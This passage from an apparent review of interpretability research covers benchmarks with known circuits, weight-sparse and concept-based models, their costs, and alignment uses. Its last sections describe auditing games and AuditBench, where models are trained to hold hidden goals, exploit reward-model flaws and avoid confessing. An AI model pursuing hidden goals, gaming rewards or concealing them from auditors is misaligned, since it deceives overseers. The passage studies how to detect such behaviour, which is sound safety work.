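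| Source of the weights | A compiler, or training towards a prescribed circuit | Training on text |

Any of these differences could make a bad tool look good. Suppose a tool picks the components whose activations change most when we swap "Mary" for "John" in a prompt. In a model that only does indirect object identification (IOI), whatever reacts to the names is probably part of the circuit. In a language model, the swap also affects components that track gender, spelling or famous people called Mary, and the tool would include those too.

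Weight-sparse models, which learn many behaviours from realistic data, fall somewhere in between.

### How realistic the semi-synthetic models are

Gupta and colleagues tested how realistic their InterpBench models were on 11 tasks. For each task, they compared a compiled transformer, the semi-synthetic one from InterpBench, and a "natural" one trained in the usual way. They ran ACDC on each at a range of thresholds, replaced every component ACDC rejected with that component's average, and measured the remaining accuracy. As the threshold rose, accuracy changed in much the same way in the semi-synthetic and natural models. The correlation between these two was consistently higher than the correlation between the compiled and natural models.

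Semi-synthetic models also look more natural in their weights than compiled ones. In the `frac_prevs` models, one MLP matrix had nearly the same weight distribution in the semi-synthetic transformer as in the natural one, while most of its weights in the compiled transformer were zero. ACDC also seemed to find circuits less easily in semi-synthetic models than in compiled ones.

The comparison is good evidence that semi-synthetic models are better test cases than compiled ones. It is weaker evidence about language models, because the natural transformers it included were also tiny and performed only one task. It also tested only one tool, ACDC, and the semi-synthetic models have unusually small gradients, which may affect other tools more. Gupta and colleagues warn that results on InterpBench may not represent results on larger models.

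### How planting the answer can change the result

How researchers build a known answer into a model can affect how easily a tool finds it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues studied this in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), using "model organisms", which are language models given extra training to have a known quirk. One quirk was to mention submarines whenever the conversation turned to military matters. The quirk is the known answer here, though nobody knows the circuit behind it.

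The researchers trained 61 such models from two language models with about a billion parameters each. They used three quirks and seven training methods, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They tried to identify the quirks with four interpretability tools. One, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

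A tool's success usually differed substantially between the training methods, even though the models behaved alike. No method consistently produced the models that were easiest to interpret. But quirks were often harder to find when the researchers had worked them into the data for a stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how unwanted behaviour would arise in practice. They were generally much harder to find in models that had learned them by imitating another model's responses.

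Semi-synthetic models could have the same problem. Strict training makes a network respond correctly to thousands of artificial interventions, which are not part of ordinary language model training. Circuits installed this way could be unusually easy or hard to find. The evidence for this is indirect, because Szablewski and colleagues tested different tools and looked for behaviours instead of circuits. A direct test would be to install the same circuit by several training methods and check whether the ranking of circuit-discovery tools stays the same.

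### Synthetic activations and real SAEs

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that results on SynthSAEBench, their benchmark of artificial activations, transfer to language models. Its results match several patterns researchers already saw in SAEs trained on real activations. These include the opposite strengths of Matryoshka and matching-pursuit SAEs, the advantage of linear classifiers over SAE latents, and the trade-off between precision and recall. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs also perform almost equally well in both settings.

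Matryoshka SAEs mostly kept their advantage across changes in how often features fire, how strongly they are correlated and how deep their hierarchy is. One exception was that standard SAEs recovered the features' directions best when the strength of each feature varied more.

A dataset with the wrong structure would be unlikely to reproduce all these patterns by chance. But researchers knew about the patterns before the benchmark existed, so it has not yet predicted any new ones. On the benchmark, matching-pursuit SAEs reconstruct better when features overlap more, a new result that researchers could test on language models. If it holds, these SAEs should have a larger reconstruction advantage on models with fewer dimensions, other things being equal.

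TopK SAEs had a large advantage on Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data, but that advantage disappeared on real activations.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched the typical size of their artificial activations to that of a layer in Pythia-160m, a small language model, but they had no such guide for most of the other settings. Varying the settings helps but cannot show the effect of a property that has no setting.

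### Programs recovered from trained transformers

Compiled models would be poor test cases if ordinary training never produced anything like a RASP program. Huang and colleagues tested this by reversing the compiler's work on small transformers trained in the usual way:

1. They rewrite the transformer as a program in a dialect of RASP. The program matches the transformer exactly if a linear map can replace each layer normalisation.
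2. They remove parts of the program that hardly affect the output. Where possible, they replace learned matrices with simple operations such as "select the previous token".
3. They accept the shortest program that gives the same answers as the transformer on at least 90% of inputs.

When the task was to find the most common character in a string, the program from the first step had 56 lines for a one-layer transformer and 16,201,616 lines for a four-layer one. Both shrank to equivalent three-line programs, which calculate each character's share of the string and choose the character with the largest share. For "a b a c", the shares are 1/2 for "a" and 1/4 each for "b" and "c", so the answer is "a".

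Huang and colleagues trained the transformers on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. At least one transformer handled the longer inputs on 8 of the 11 algorithmic tasks, and the method worked on all 8 but on none of the other 3. Transformers also handled longer inputs for 14 of the 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. The method worked on 9 of those 14 and on none of the other 3.

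The method did not find a short program in transformers that had failed to learn a general rule. These failures make its successes more convincing, because pruning can find a circuit even for a nonsense task, and this method might likewise have found a short program in any transformer.

Trained transformers therefore learn algorithms like those in compiled models, at least when the task has a short program and the transformer has learned a general solution. Huang and colleagues think a simple program is unlikely to describe a whole language model but might describe parts of one. When the task was to copy a string with no repeated tokens, they recovered the same two-step mechanism that other researchers have found in real language models, where it completes "Dursley" after "D".

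### An attack that also worked on dense models

Gao and colleagues used their bracket-counting circuit to find a weakness that dense models share. Because the circuit averages its signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, a long list should dilute the signal. Suppose the model treats a list as nested when the average is above 0.1. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model would wrongly close the longer list with a single bracket.

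The full sparse model did fail on long nested lists, and its failures closely followed the strength of the channel that holds the average. Dense models of similar ability failed on the same kind of input, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the attack is not specific to sparse models.

This is one of the few cases in which someone learned something from a readable circuit and then confirmed it on dense models. The result shows that the models share a weakness, but they might not share a mechanism. A small dense model could fail to track brackets in a long list for other reasons, such as attending too little to distant tokens. The evidence for a shared mechanism would be much better if researchers found a signal in the dense model that fades with length in the same way, and restored the right answer by strengthening it.

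Gao and colleagues also found that mostly the same tokens are hard for sparse and dense models to predict. This is weaker evidence that results carry over, because some tokens are harder to predict for any model trained on the same code.

### Bridges between a sparse and a dense model

The most direct way to connect sparse and dense models is to train a sparse model to match a particular dense one. Gao and colleagues did this by placing a bridge before every attention block and every MLP. Each bridge has an encoder that turns dense activations into sparse ones and a decoder that does the reverse. The encoder applies a linear map and keeps only the largest results, and the decoder is linear.

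Let $h_i^d$ and $h_i^s$ be the dense and sparse activations at point $i$, and let $f_i$ and $g_i$ be the encoder and decoder there. The first loss term measures how well each one translates:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NMSE}} = \sum_i \text{NMSE}\big(f_i(h_i^d),\, h_i^s\big) + \text{NMSE}\big(g_i(h_i^s),\, h_i^d\big)$$

NMSE is the squared error divided by the typical size of the target, so that layers with large activations do not dominate.

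Accurate translation on average is not enough, because a small error could remove something that later layers need. Two more terms therefore test what happens when one model takes over from the other partway through:

$$\mathcal{L}_{d \to s} = \sum_i \text{KL}\big(y^d,\, S_i(f_i(h_i^d))\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{s \to d} = \sum_i \text{KL}\big(y^d,\, D_i(g_i(h_i^s))\big)$$

Here $y^d$ is the dense model's normal output, and $S_i$ and $D_i$ are the parts of the sparse and dense models after point $i$. In the left term, the dense model runs up to point $i$ and the sparse model finishes. In the right term, they swap places. The loss is low if these hybrids predict the same next token as the dense model. The sparse model also keeps its ordinary training loss for predicting text.

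Ideally, every mixture of sparse and dense blocks would work. A four-layer model has eight blocks, counting attention and MLPs separately, so there are $2^8 = 256$ mixtures. To save computation, Gao and colleagues trained only on mixtures that switch between the sparse and dense models once.

They then used the bridges to steer a four-layer dense model. They found a small circuit in the sparse model and chose by hand one channel that seemed to represent a useful feature. They calculated how the channel's value would change if the prompt were different, and used the decoder to translate that change into the dense model's activations. Suppose the channel is 2 after a double quotation mark and −1 after a single one, a change of −3. If the decoder represents the channel by the vector (0.5, 0.2), the full change to the dense model is (−1.5, −0.6), apart from a correction for the two models' different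 scales. Steering at half strength adds half of that.

In one experiment, the prompt contained a string that opened with a double quotation mark. The researchers moved the channel for quote type towards its value for a single quotation mark, and the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. In the other, the prompt ended in `return True`, which should be followed by a new line. The researchers moved a channel towards its value for `while True`, which should be followed by a colon. The colon became more likely, but the effect was weaker than in the first experiment. Gao and colleagues suggest that the change only partly edited the dense model's representation.

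These results show that a feature found in a sparse model can correspond to a direction that affects a dense model's answer, but not that the dense model computes the feature in the same way. Researchers can also find such directions without a sparse model, by comparing average activations on two kinds of prompt, as Makelov and colleagues did for IOI. To show that the two models share a circuit, researchers would need to translate several of the circuit's steps into the dense model and check that changing an earlier step there changes the later ones as expected.

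The bridged model also learned to match the dense one, so it is weak evidence about whether models trained separately have the same circuits. We would still need evidence that results from an ordinary sparse model carry over to dense ones.

### Small circuits in ordinary neurons

Dense models may be less different from sparse ones than researchers assumed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined subject-verb agreement, as in "The secretaries near the cars have", in the dense model Llama 3.1 8B. It challenged the belief, held by many because of superposition, that circuits made of individual neurons would be too large to be useful.

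About 200 MLP neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. Ablating those neurons removed nearly all of it, which suggests that no separate mechanism compensated for their loss. Circuits made of SAE latents were no smaller than the circuit of neurons.

Arora and colleagues found smaller circuits than earlier work because they made two changes. They measured the neurons' own activations, whereas earlier comparisons used the MLP's output, which mixes the neurons together. This change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also used a more accurate method to estimate each neuron's importance from gradients.

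In a second test, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The method selected 257 neurons, and the researchers chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Strengthening or weakening five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. On most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

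A dense model's circuits can involve few neurons even without weight-sparse training. This makes it more plausible that tools tested on circuits of individual neurons could work on dense models, but it also weakens one argument for weight-sparse training.

The circuits also differ in how many connections they have. Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 neurons most important for verb agreement and needed about 100,000 connections to preserve just over 80% of the model's preference. Gao and colleagues' circuit for closing quotation marks has 9. The tasks and models are too different for a fair comparison, but a person can follow only the smaller circuit. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that even the neurons in a reasonably complete circuit are too many for a person to interpret easily. Even if a tool finds the right neurons in a dense model, we may therefore be unable to say how they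 work together.

### Comparing how tools rank on both kinds of model

The most useful experiment would be to rank many tools on known models, rank the same tools on dense models, and see whether the rankings agree. The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

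Here $n$ is the number of tools and $d$ is the difference between a tool's two ranks. Suppose five tools rank as follows:

| Tool | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank on known models | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Rank on dense models | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| $d^2$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because 8 of the 120 ways to rank five tools would agree at least this well. Unrelated rankings would therefore produce a correlation of 0.8 or more about 7% of the time. With ten tools, the chance would be below 1%.

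*MIB*'s scores allow a small version of this experiment. *MIB* tested ten tools on IOI, using one semi-synthetic model and two dense ones, GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. The table gives the rank correlations calculated from the published scores. The last column leaves out exact single-edge ablation, which *MIB* ran on fewer examples.

| Models compared | All ten tools | Without exact ablation |
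|---|---|---|
| Known model and GPT-2 small | −0.03 | 0.35 |
| Known model and Qwen-2.5 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5 | 0.47 | 0.89 |

Without exact ablation, the tools' results on the two dense models correlate closely with each other but only moderately with their results on the known model. With nine tools, a correlation has to reach about 0.6 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Several of the tools are variants of one another, so there are fewer than nine independent comparisons.

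Exact ablation is a problem for the argument that known models set a minimum bar. It did worse than random scores on the known model but did best on GPT-2 small. Anyone screening tools on the known model would have rejected it. But it came ninth of ten on Qwen-2.5, so rejecting it might still have been right.

Part of the disagreement may come from the scoring, because *MIB* checked edges on the known model and behaviour on the dense ones. Scoring behaviour on the known model as well would show how much of the disagreement comes from the models.

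A convincing test of whether results carry over would need dozens of known models with different circuits, several dense models, and at least ten tools that work in different ways. It would also need a better score for dense models than preserved behaviour, such as how well a tool's circuit predicts the effects of new interventions. The 2025 competition based on *MIB* produced several new methods, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports their scores on dense models but not on the known model. Running those methods on the known model would be an easy way to start.

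## Whether interpretable-by-design models can match frontier models

If results from small known models don't carry over to dense ones, we could avoid the problem by using readable models instead. They would need to be about as capable as frontier models, at a price someone would pay. So far, the designs that reveal most of a model's computation are either very expensive or limited to simple tasks.

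### Why zeros don't save computing power

Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Up to 999 of every 1,000 weights in a sparse model are zero, but this doesn't save computation because the chips still multiply by the zeros, even though doing so adds nothing to the result.

Modern GPUs get most of their speed from tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. On an Nvidia H100, the tensor cores can do about 989 trillion operations per second, while the ordinary circuits can do only about 60 trillion. One block can measure 128 by 256, or 32,768 entries. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero and the nonzero weights are scattered at random, a block contains about 33 of them. Almost no block is empty, so the chip can skip almost none of them, and nearly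 all of its multiplications are by zero.

A sparse kernel is a program that processes only the nonzero weights. It has to use the ordinary circuits, which are about 16 times slower than tensor cores, but when 0.1% of the weights are nonzero it does 1,000 times fewer multiplications. The multiplications alone would run about 60 times faster, but fetching scattered numbers from memory also takes time. Gao and colleagues found that sparse kernels were faster than tensor cores only when fewer than about 1% of the weights were nonzero. If the time falls in proportion to the number of nonzero weights below that threshold, a matrix with 0.1% nonzero weights would take a tenth of the dense time.

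Sparse kernels would help less with training, which needs three multiplications of similar size for each weight matrix. The first computes the layer's output, the second passes the error back to the previous layer, and the third calculates how each weight should change. The third multiplies two dense matrices, and training needs the result even for weights that are currently zero, because any of them might grow enough to replace a nonzero one. So even if the other two multiplications took no time, training would be at most three times as fast. The optimiser also stores running averages for every weight, and training went worse when Gao and colleagues kept only the most important of these.

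Some GPUs can also run faster when at least two weights in every group of four are zero. This at most doubles the speed, and Gao and colleagues usually gained less.

Sparse experts might recover more efficiency. A mixture-of-experts model that sent each token through 2 of 64 equal sub-networks would do one thirty-second of the computation needed to run them all. Gao and colleagues are enthusiastic about combining this with sparse weights, and think it might also let a model have more nonzero weights without becoming harder to read, because each token would use only some of them.

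They consider these engineering problems solvable, and they trained their models without sparse kernels, so better software could probably lower the ratio. But they argue that even specialised chips could never process scattered weights as efficiently as dense ones, because the chips would need extra wiring to bring each weight to the right circuit.

### What a sparse GPT-3 would cost

Gao and colleagues hope to build an interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3. The original has 175 billion weights, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so the total was

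$$6 \times (1.75 \times 10^{11}) \times (3 \times 10^{11}) \approx 3 \times 10^{23}$$

The largest known training run listed by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, is xAI's Grok 4. Companies rarely publish these figures, so newer runs may be larger. At today's ratio, training a sparse equivalent of Grok 4 would take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation.

| Model | Training operations |
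|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ |
| Sparse equivalent of GPT-3 | 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Sparse equivalent of Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁸ to 5 × 10²⁹ |

A sparse GPT-3 would therefore take between 6% and 60% of the computing power used to train Grok 4. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Jaeho Lee, 2025) refers to runs per month. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a common estimate, that data centre could train a sparse GPT-3 in roughly two days to three weeks. A leading company could afford this, but the model would only have the abilities of one from 2020.

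Training a sparse Grok 4 is far from feasible. According to an estimate in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the AI news site Transformer, a training run of 10²⁷ operations would need at least 200,000 GPUs. A sparse Grok 4 would need at least 50 times as many, or ten million, for the same length of time.

Epoch AI finds that the computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it takes about three years to grow 100-fold and a little over four to grow 1,000-fold. If sparse models continued to need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as equally capable dense models, and companies used their largest training runs for sparse models, those models would stay three to four years behind dense ones.

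However, Gao and colleagues measured the ratio only on small models trained on Python code. If it is 100 for a dense model trained with 10¹⁹ operations and doubles with every tenfold increase in the dense model's training compute, it will be about 2,200 at GPT-3's scale, and a sparse equivalent of GPT-3 will take more compute to train than Grok 4 did. If the ratio halves with each tenfold increase instead, the sparse equivalent will take only 4 to 5 times as much compute as GPT-3. Nobody has published measurements that show which is closer to the truth.

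Gao and colleagues could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, so money would not solve the whole problem. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, so even a sparse version that needed only a thousandth as many nonzero weights would have 175 million. Gao and colleagues also found that training on more text improved a model's predictions but generally made its circuits larger, and GPT-3 was trained on more than eight times as much text as any of their models.

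### Limiting active neurons instead of weights

Sparse activations seem to cost much less than sparse weights. To measure the cost, Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 small versions of their Sparse Transformer with different MLP widths and different limits on active neurons. The loss roughly followed

$$\mathcal{L} = 1.696 \cdot M^{-0.038} \cdot K^{-0.015}$$

where $M$ is the width of the MLP layers relative to the residual stream and $K$ is the number of neurons that may be active. Lowering $K$ from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%. To cancel this out, the layers have to be $8^{0.015/0.038} \approx 2.3$ times as wide.

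A comparison with a model that has 64 active neurons understates the extra width that sparsity requires, because that model is already sparse. The main Sparse Transformer had 8,192 neurons per layer, while a model with no limit on active neurons reached the same loss with 1,024. Sparsity therefore required layers eight times as wide, which is still far less than a 100-fold increase in computing power.

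The Sparse Transformer's neurons were much easier to describe than those of the dense model with the same loss. They scored 87% on the usual automated test of labels, compared with 61% for the dense model's neurons and 50% for guessing. For 14 of 15 further prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons recovered at least 95% of the probability the model gave to its prediction.

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that large, highly sparse models may not have to sacrifice performance. Their evidence comes from five-layer models trained on children's stories. The design leaves attention unchanged, so the circuits show which neurons matter but not what determines where the attention heads attend.

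### Models that turn into code

The most readable designs produce a program. A Transformer Program, a design from 2023, is a transformer that people can convert into Python after training. Its residual stream holds separate named variables instead of one shared vector. Each attention head uses a matching rule to copy or add values, and each MLP works as a lookup table. Early in training, a head may read a blend of several variables, but training gradually narrows the blend to one.

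In *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained these models on nine algorithmic tasks. One task was to replace each symbol in a list with the number of times it occurs, so that 1, 5, 1, 2 becomes 2, 1, 2, 1. The best program got every answer right on a random test set. But a formal verifier, which searches systematically for inputs that break a specification, found that when given seven 4s, the program answered 6 at every position instead of 7.

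The code showed that the program had correctly counted seven 4s, but its list of possible answers stopped at 6 because no training example had needed a 7. A second model with the same design failed on 42 of the 335,922 possible inputs, or about one in 8,000, so a random test could easily miss them all. After the researchers added training examples with larger counts, five retrained models answered every possible input correctly. Readable models have an advantage here, since few people could find and explain such an error in an ordinary transformer.

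The harder tasks went less well. Earlier studies had scored each token separately, which can hide how often a complete answer is wrong.

| Task | Correct tokens | Correct complete answers |
|---|---|---|
| Counting occurrences | 100% | 100% |
| Sorting | 100% | 100% |
| Ranking symbols by frequency | 83% | 16% |
| Addition with hints | 92% | 40% |
| Addition | 75% | 3% |

Better training data raised accuracy on addition to 76%. But forcing the model to make definite choices can destroy what it has learned. Partway through one run, the model with blended choices got 90.5% of additions right, while the program extracted from it got 14% right.

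Readable code can also be hard to understand. One program had to rank the symbols in 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4 by frequency, and it answered 4, 4, 1 instead of 4, 3, 1. It correctly counted four 4s, but for the second position its learned weights turned that count into a penalty of 8.6 for answering 3 and only 1.4 for answering 4. This outweighed the scores from the rest of the program, which slightly favoured 3 (15.9 against 15.8). Lee and colleagues could trace every number behind the mistake, but they did not work out the program's overall method for ranking.

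*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) presents the Discrete Transformer, which is designed to yield shorter programs. Its residual stream is a list of numbers, and each component appends a number instead of changing the existing ones. An attention head copies one number from one position. Each small MLP usually takes two numbers and returns one.

After training, the researchers test whether each head follows a simple rule, such as "copy from the previous position" or "copy the largest recent value". They then search for a formula that matches each MLP's inputs and outputs. The method recovered a working program for detecting whether exactly one of the last two bits is a 1. On tasks with whole-number steps, it did about as well as an earlier method for recurrent networks, and it could also handle tasks with continuous values.

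These designs are far from matching a language model. Lee and colleagues wrote correct programs by hand for comparison and found that even some simple operations can take many layers or very large lookup tables.

### Language models with named concepts

Steerling-8B, Guide Labs' model with a concept layer, is much closer to a practical language model. It fills in masked words, one block of 64 tokens at a time. Madsen and colleagues compared it with open models of similar size. The first column of scores averages seven tests of the base models, and the second averages six tests of the versions trained to follow instructions.

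| Model | Base | Instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| **Steerling-8B** | **51.6** | **33.6** |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base version of Steerling-8B scores about 11% below the average of the models it was compared with. Madsen and colleagues call this competitive because those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The gap grows to 26% after instruction training. Most of those models date from 2023 or 2024, and Steerling-8B took 7.6 × 10²² operations to train, less than one six-thousandth of Grok 4's total. The scores therefore show that a concept layer can work in a useful model, but they don't show whether it can work in a frontier model.

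The rival models also used different training data, so we can't use the table to measure how much the concept layer hurts performance. To measure this, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the layer, over a 1,000-fold range of computing power. The layer changed the way loss falls with computing power by a small, fixed amount, and loss fell slightly faster with the layer. This is partly because the smallest models were at a disadvantage, since the layer accounts for about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model and only about 4% in Steerling-8B. A better test would be to train a second 8-billion-parameter model on the same data without the concept layer.

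Most of the model stays opaque, since almost all the parameters outside that 4% belong to the transformer beneath the concept layer. The concept layer is also only partly labelled. For every named concept, it has about three that the model learned without labels, and it also has a remainder that belongs to no concept.

Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 0.876 of the output on average, but this figure counts both named and unnamed concepts. For example, if the named concepts add 2 to a word's score, the unnamed ones add 5 and the remainder adds 1, the measure is 7/8, or 0.875, even though the named concepts supply only a quarter of the score. Madsen and colleagues could have raised the measure to 1 by removing the remainder, but they kept it because the model performed noticeably worse without it. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* describes this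 drop in performance as a common problem, because a strict concept layer can discard information that its concepts don't cover.

In its announcement of *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs describes the model as able to trace any token to the prompt, to human concepts and to its training data. For the training data, the system finds text that resembles the output, but Madsen and colleagues say that this does not show that the text caused the output.

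A short forum post, also called *Steerling-8B*, questions whether the named concepts drive the model's decisions, because training a model to activate the right labels could make it look interpretable without making it so. This objection fails at the last step, where the concepts' contributions are part of the sum that gives each word its score. But it may hold for the rest of the model, since the transformer could select a word through some unreadable computation and then activate whichever concepts produce that word.

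One response is to put concepts deeper in the network, as *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) does at several layers of text classifiers. These classifiers learn their own concepts instead of starting from a list of named ones, so people still have to work out what each concept means.

### Splitting up the weights of an existing model

Another option is to keep the dense model and rewrite its weights in a sparser form. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace a weight matrix $W$ with the product of two sparse matrices, $A$ and $B$. They choose these to minimise

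$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert hW - hAB \rVert^2 \quad \text{with at most } K \text{ nonzero entries in } A \text{ and } B \text{ together}$$

where $h$ is an activation that the model produces on ordinary text. The new matrices therefore have to be accurate on inputs that actually occur, and can be less accurate elsewhere.

A matrix with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. We could replace it with 1,000 small units that each read from 20 inputs and write to 20 outputs, for 40,000 connections in total. An average input feeds 20 units, which together can reach up to 400 outputs, so two very sparse matrices can imitate a much denser one. Researchers can then ablate the units one at a time to find a circuit, as they would with neurons.

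Yan and colleagues replaced single matrices in models as large as Qwen3.5-27B. Their method was as accurate as transcoders and other trained replacements while using less than 1% as much data. The circuits it found usually needed fewer connections to do the same task. They also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small at once. Errors add up when so many matrices change together, so the researchers retrained the nonzero values afterwards.

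This avoids training a sparse model, and the dense model keeps its abilities. But the circuits describe the replacement, which only approximates the original. The units also read from and write to the dense model's channels, each of which may carry several unrelated features. A unit with 20 inputs is easier to trace than one with 1,000, but a person may still be unable to say what it does.

### Evidence that would settle the question

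There is some evidence that larger models can be easier to interpret. Wider weight-sparse models had smaller circuits and made better predictions. Madsen and colleagues found that all four of their interpretability measures improved with more computing power, though these measure how well the concept layer works, not how much of the transformer people can understand.

Gao and colleagues measured circuits on simple choices between two pieces of code, but people want larger models for harder tasks. The abilities those tasks require may not have short explanations in a model of any size. Even in small sparse models, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found reliable short descriptions for only about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects.

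Smaller circuits can also have more complicated parts. Gao and colleagues tested whether they could replace every node in a circuit with a switch between two values. This generally worked better in wider models and worse in models with fewer nonzero weights. A person studying one of these sparser models would have fewer connections to trace, but would have to explain how strongly each node fires as well as when.

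Sceptics of weight-sparse training should reconsider if someone trains a model with hundreds of millions of nonzero weights and its circuits for the same 20 tasks stay as small. The evidence would be more convincing if researchers could also explain something smaller models can't do, such as solving a problem in several steps, and use the explanation to predict new mistakes. The cost ratio would also have to hold steady or fall as models grow.

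If the ratio rises with size, or if circuits keep growing even when researchers widen the model, sparse models would remain useful for research but could not replace frontier models.

For concept-based models, the most informative experiment would be to train a much larger model that uses only named concepts, with no remainder. If it performed nearly as well as an ordinary model, named concepts would be enough for good predictions. If it performed much worse, part of what makes language models capable would be missing from any list of concepts we know how to write.

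## What each approach could contribute to alignment

Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Interpretability could contribute by revealing deception and hidden goals, providing evidence that a model is safe to release, or leading to a general theory of how models think. Most of the circuits researchers fully understand do things like close quotation marks and sort lists, so studying them can't do any of this directly. Developers could still use these circuits to learn which tools to trust, and the work could lead to larger models that people can check for themselves.

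### What a clean result is worth

A model might behave well in every test and still have a goal that its developers don't know about. A tool that examines the model's activations could reveal the goal, but it could also miss it and leave the developers overconfident.

Suppose 10 of 100 models have a hidden goal, and a tool correctly clears 85 of the other 90. The value of a clean result depends on how many of the 10 the tool misses.

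| Hidden goals missed | Models cleared | Share of cleared models with a hidden goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 86 | 1.2% |
| 5 of 10 | 90 | 5.6% |
| 9 of 10 | 94 | 9.6% |

If 10% of models have a hidden goal and a tool misses nine out of ten of those goals, a model that passes the tool's test is almost as likely to have one as an untested model. Developers can measure a tool's miss rate only where they already know what it should find. Korznikov and colleagues did this with synthetic data, and three of the four kinds of sparse autoencoder they tested missed more than 90% of the true features.

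A tool that did well on such tests could help any developer, because it would work on models they have already trained. But no known circuit implements deception. Researchers could compile a program that sorts lists correctly unless a particular token appears, and check whether a tool finds the trigger. A deceptive model, though, also has to represent what is true and then say something else because of what the listener will believe, and that would be far harder to write as a RASP program.

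### Searching for a planted goal

Auditing games come closer to the real problem. One team trains a dense model to have a hidden goal, and other teams try to identify that goal. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an early game in which the model learned to exploit known flaws in its reward model, the system that scores answers during training. Further training taught it not to reveal this. Several teams found the hidden goal, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without those samples failed.

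In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind considers this game valuable but doubts that some of the winning methods would work on a model that had developed a hidden goal by itself. Those methods amounted to an elaborate text search, because a small share of the documents that the teams in the game received were obviously suspicious.

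The game's organisers can tell whether a team has named the right goal, but they can't tell whether it has correctly explained how the model pursues that goal, because they don't know the model's circuit. By contrast, compiled and semi-synthetic models have known circuits, but their behaviour is harmless.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) turned the game into a benchmark with 56 models. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, in a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. Each behaviour was planted in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

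An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most effective additional tool raised this to 58% without using the model's internals. With this tool, a second language model writes many opening passages, and the target model continues each one as plain text instead of replying as an assistant.

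Tools that use the model's internals helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. SAEs gave little benefit on any group, and steering the models towards honesty lowered the overall rate to 22.3%. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, much as Szablewski and colleagues found with their quirks.

The agent may have caused some of these failures. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce the right evidence without improving the agent's guesses. The agent sometimes hardly used the tool, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or failed to turn it into a hypothesis. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively small model, so a stronger model might get more out of the same tools.

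### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Success in auditing games does not seem to carry over to behaviour that arises naturally. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, searched for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and tested its causes by editing the prompts. In one conversation, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B about a function that picks a random number. The function multiplies a random fraction by its first argument, rounds down, and adds its second argument:

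```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

With the arguments 10 and 2, the function returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses, in this case 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the misleading names had apparently caused it.

Experiments like this give a way to score interpretability tools. The researchers showed an AI agent a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour substantially. They counted an edit as effective if it changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the change was at most 15 points. Some agents saw only the conversation, while others could also use one of these tools:

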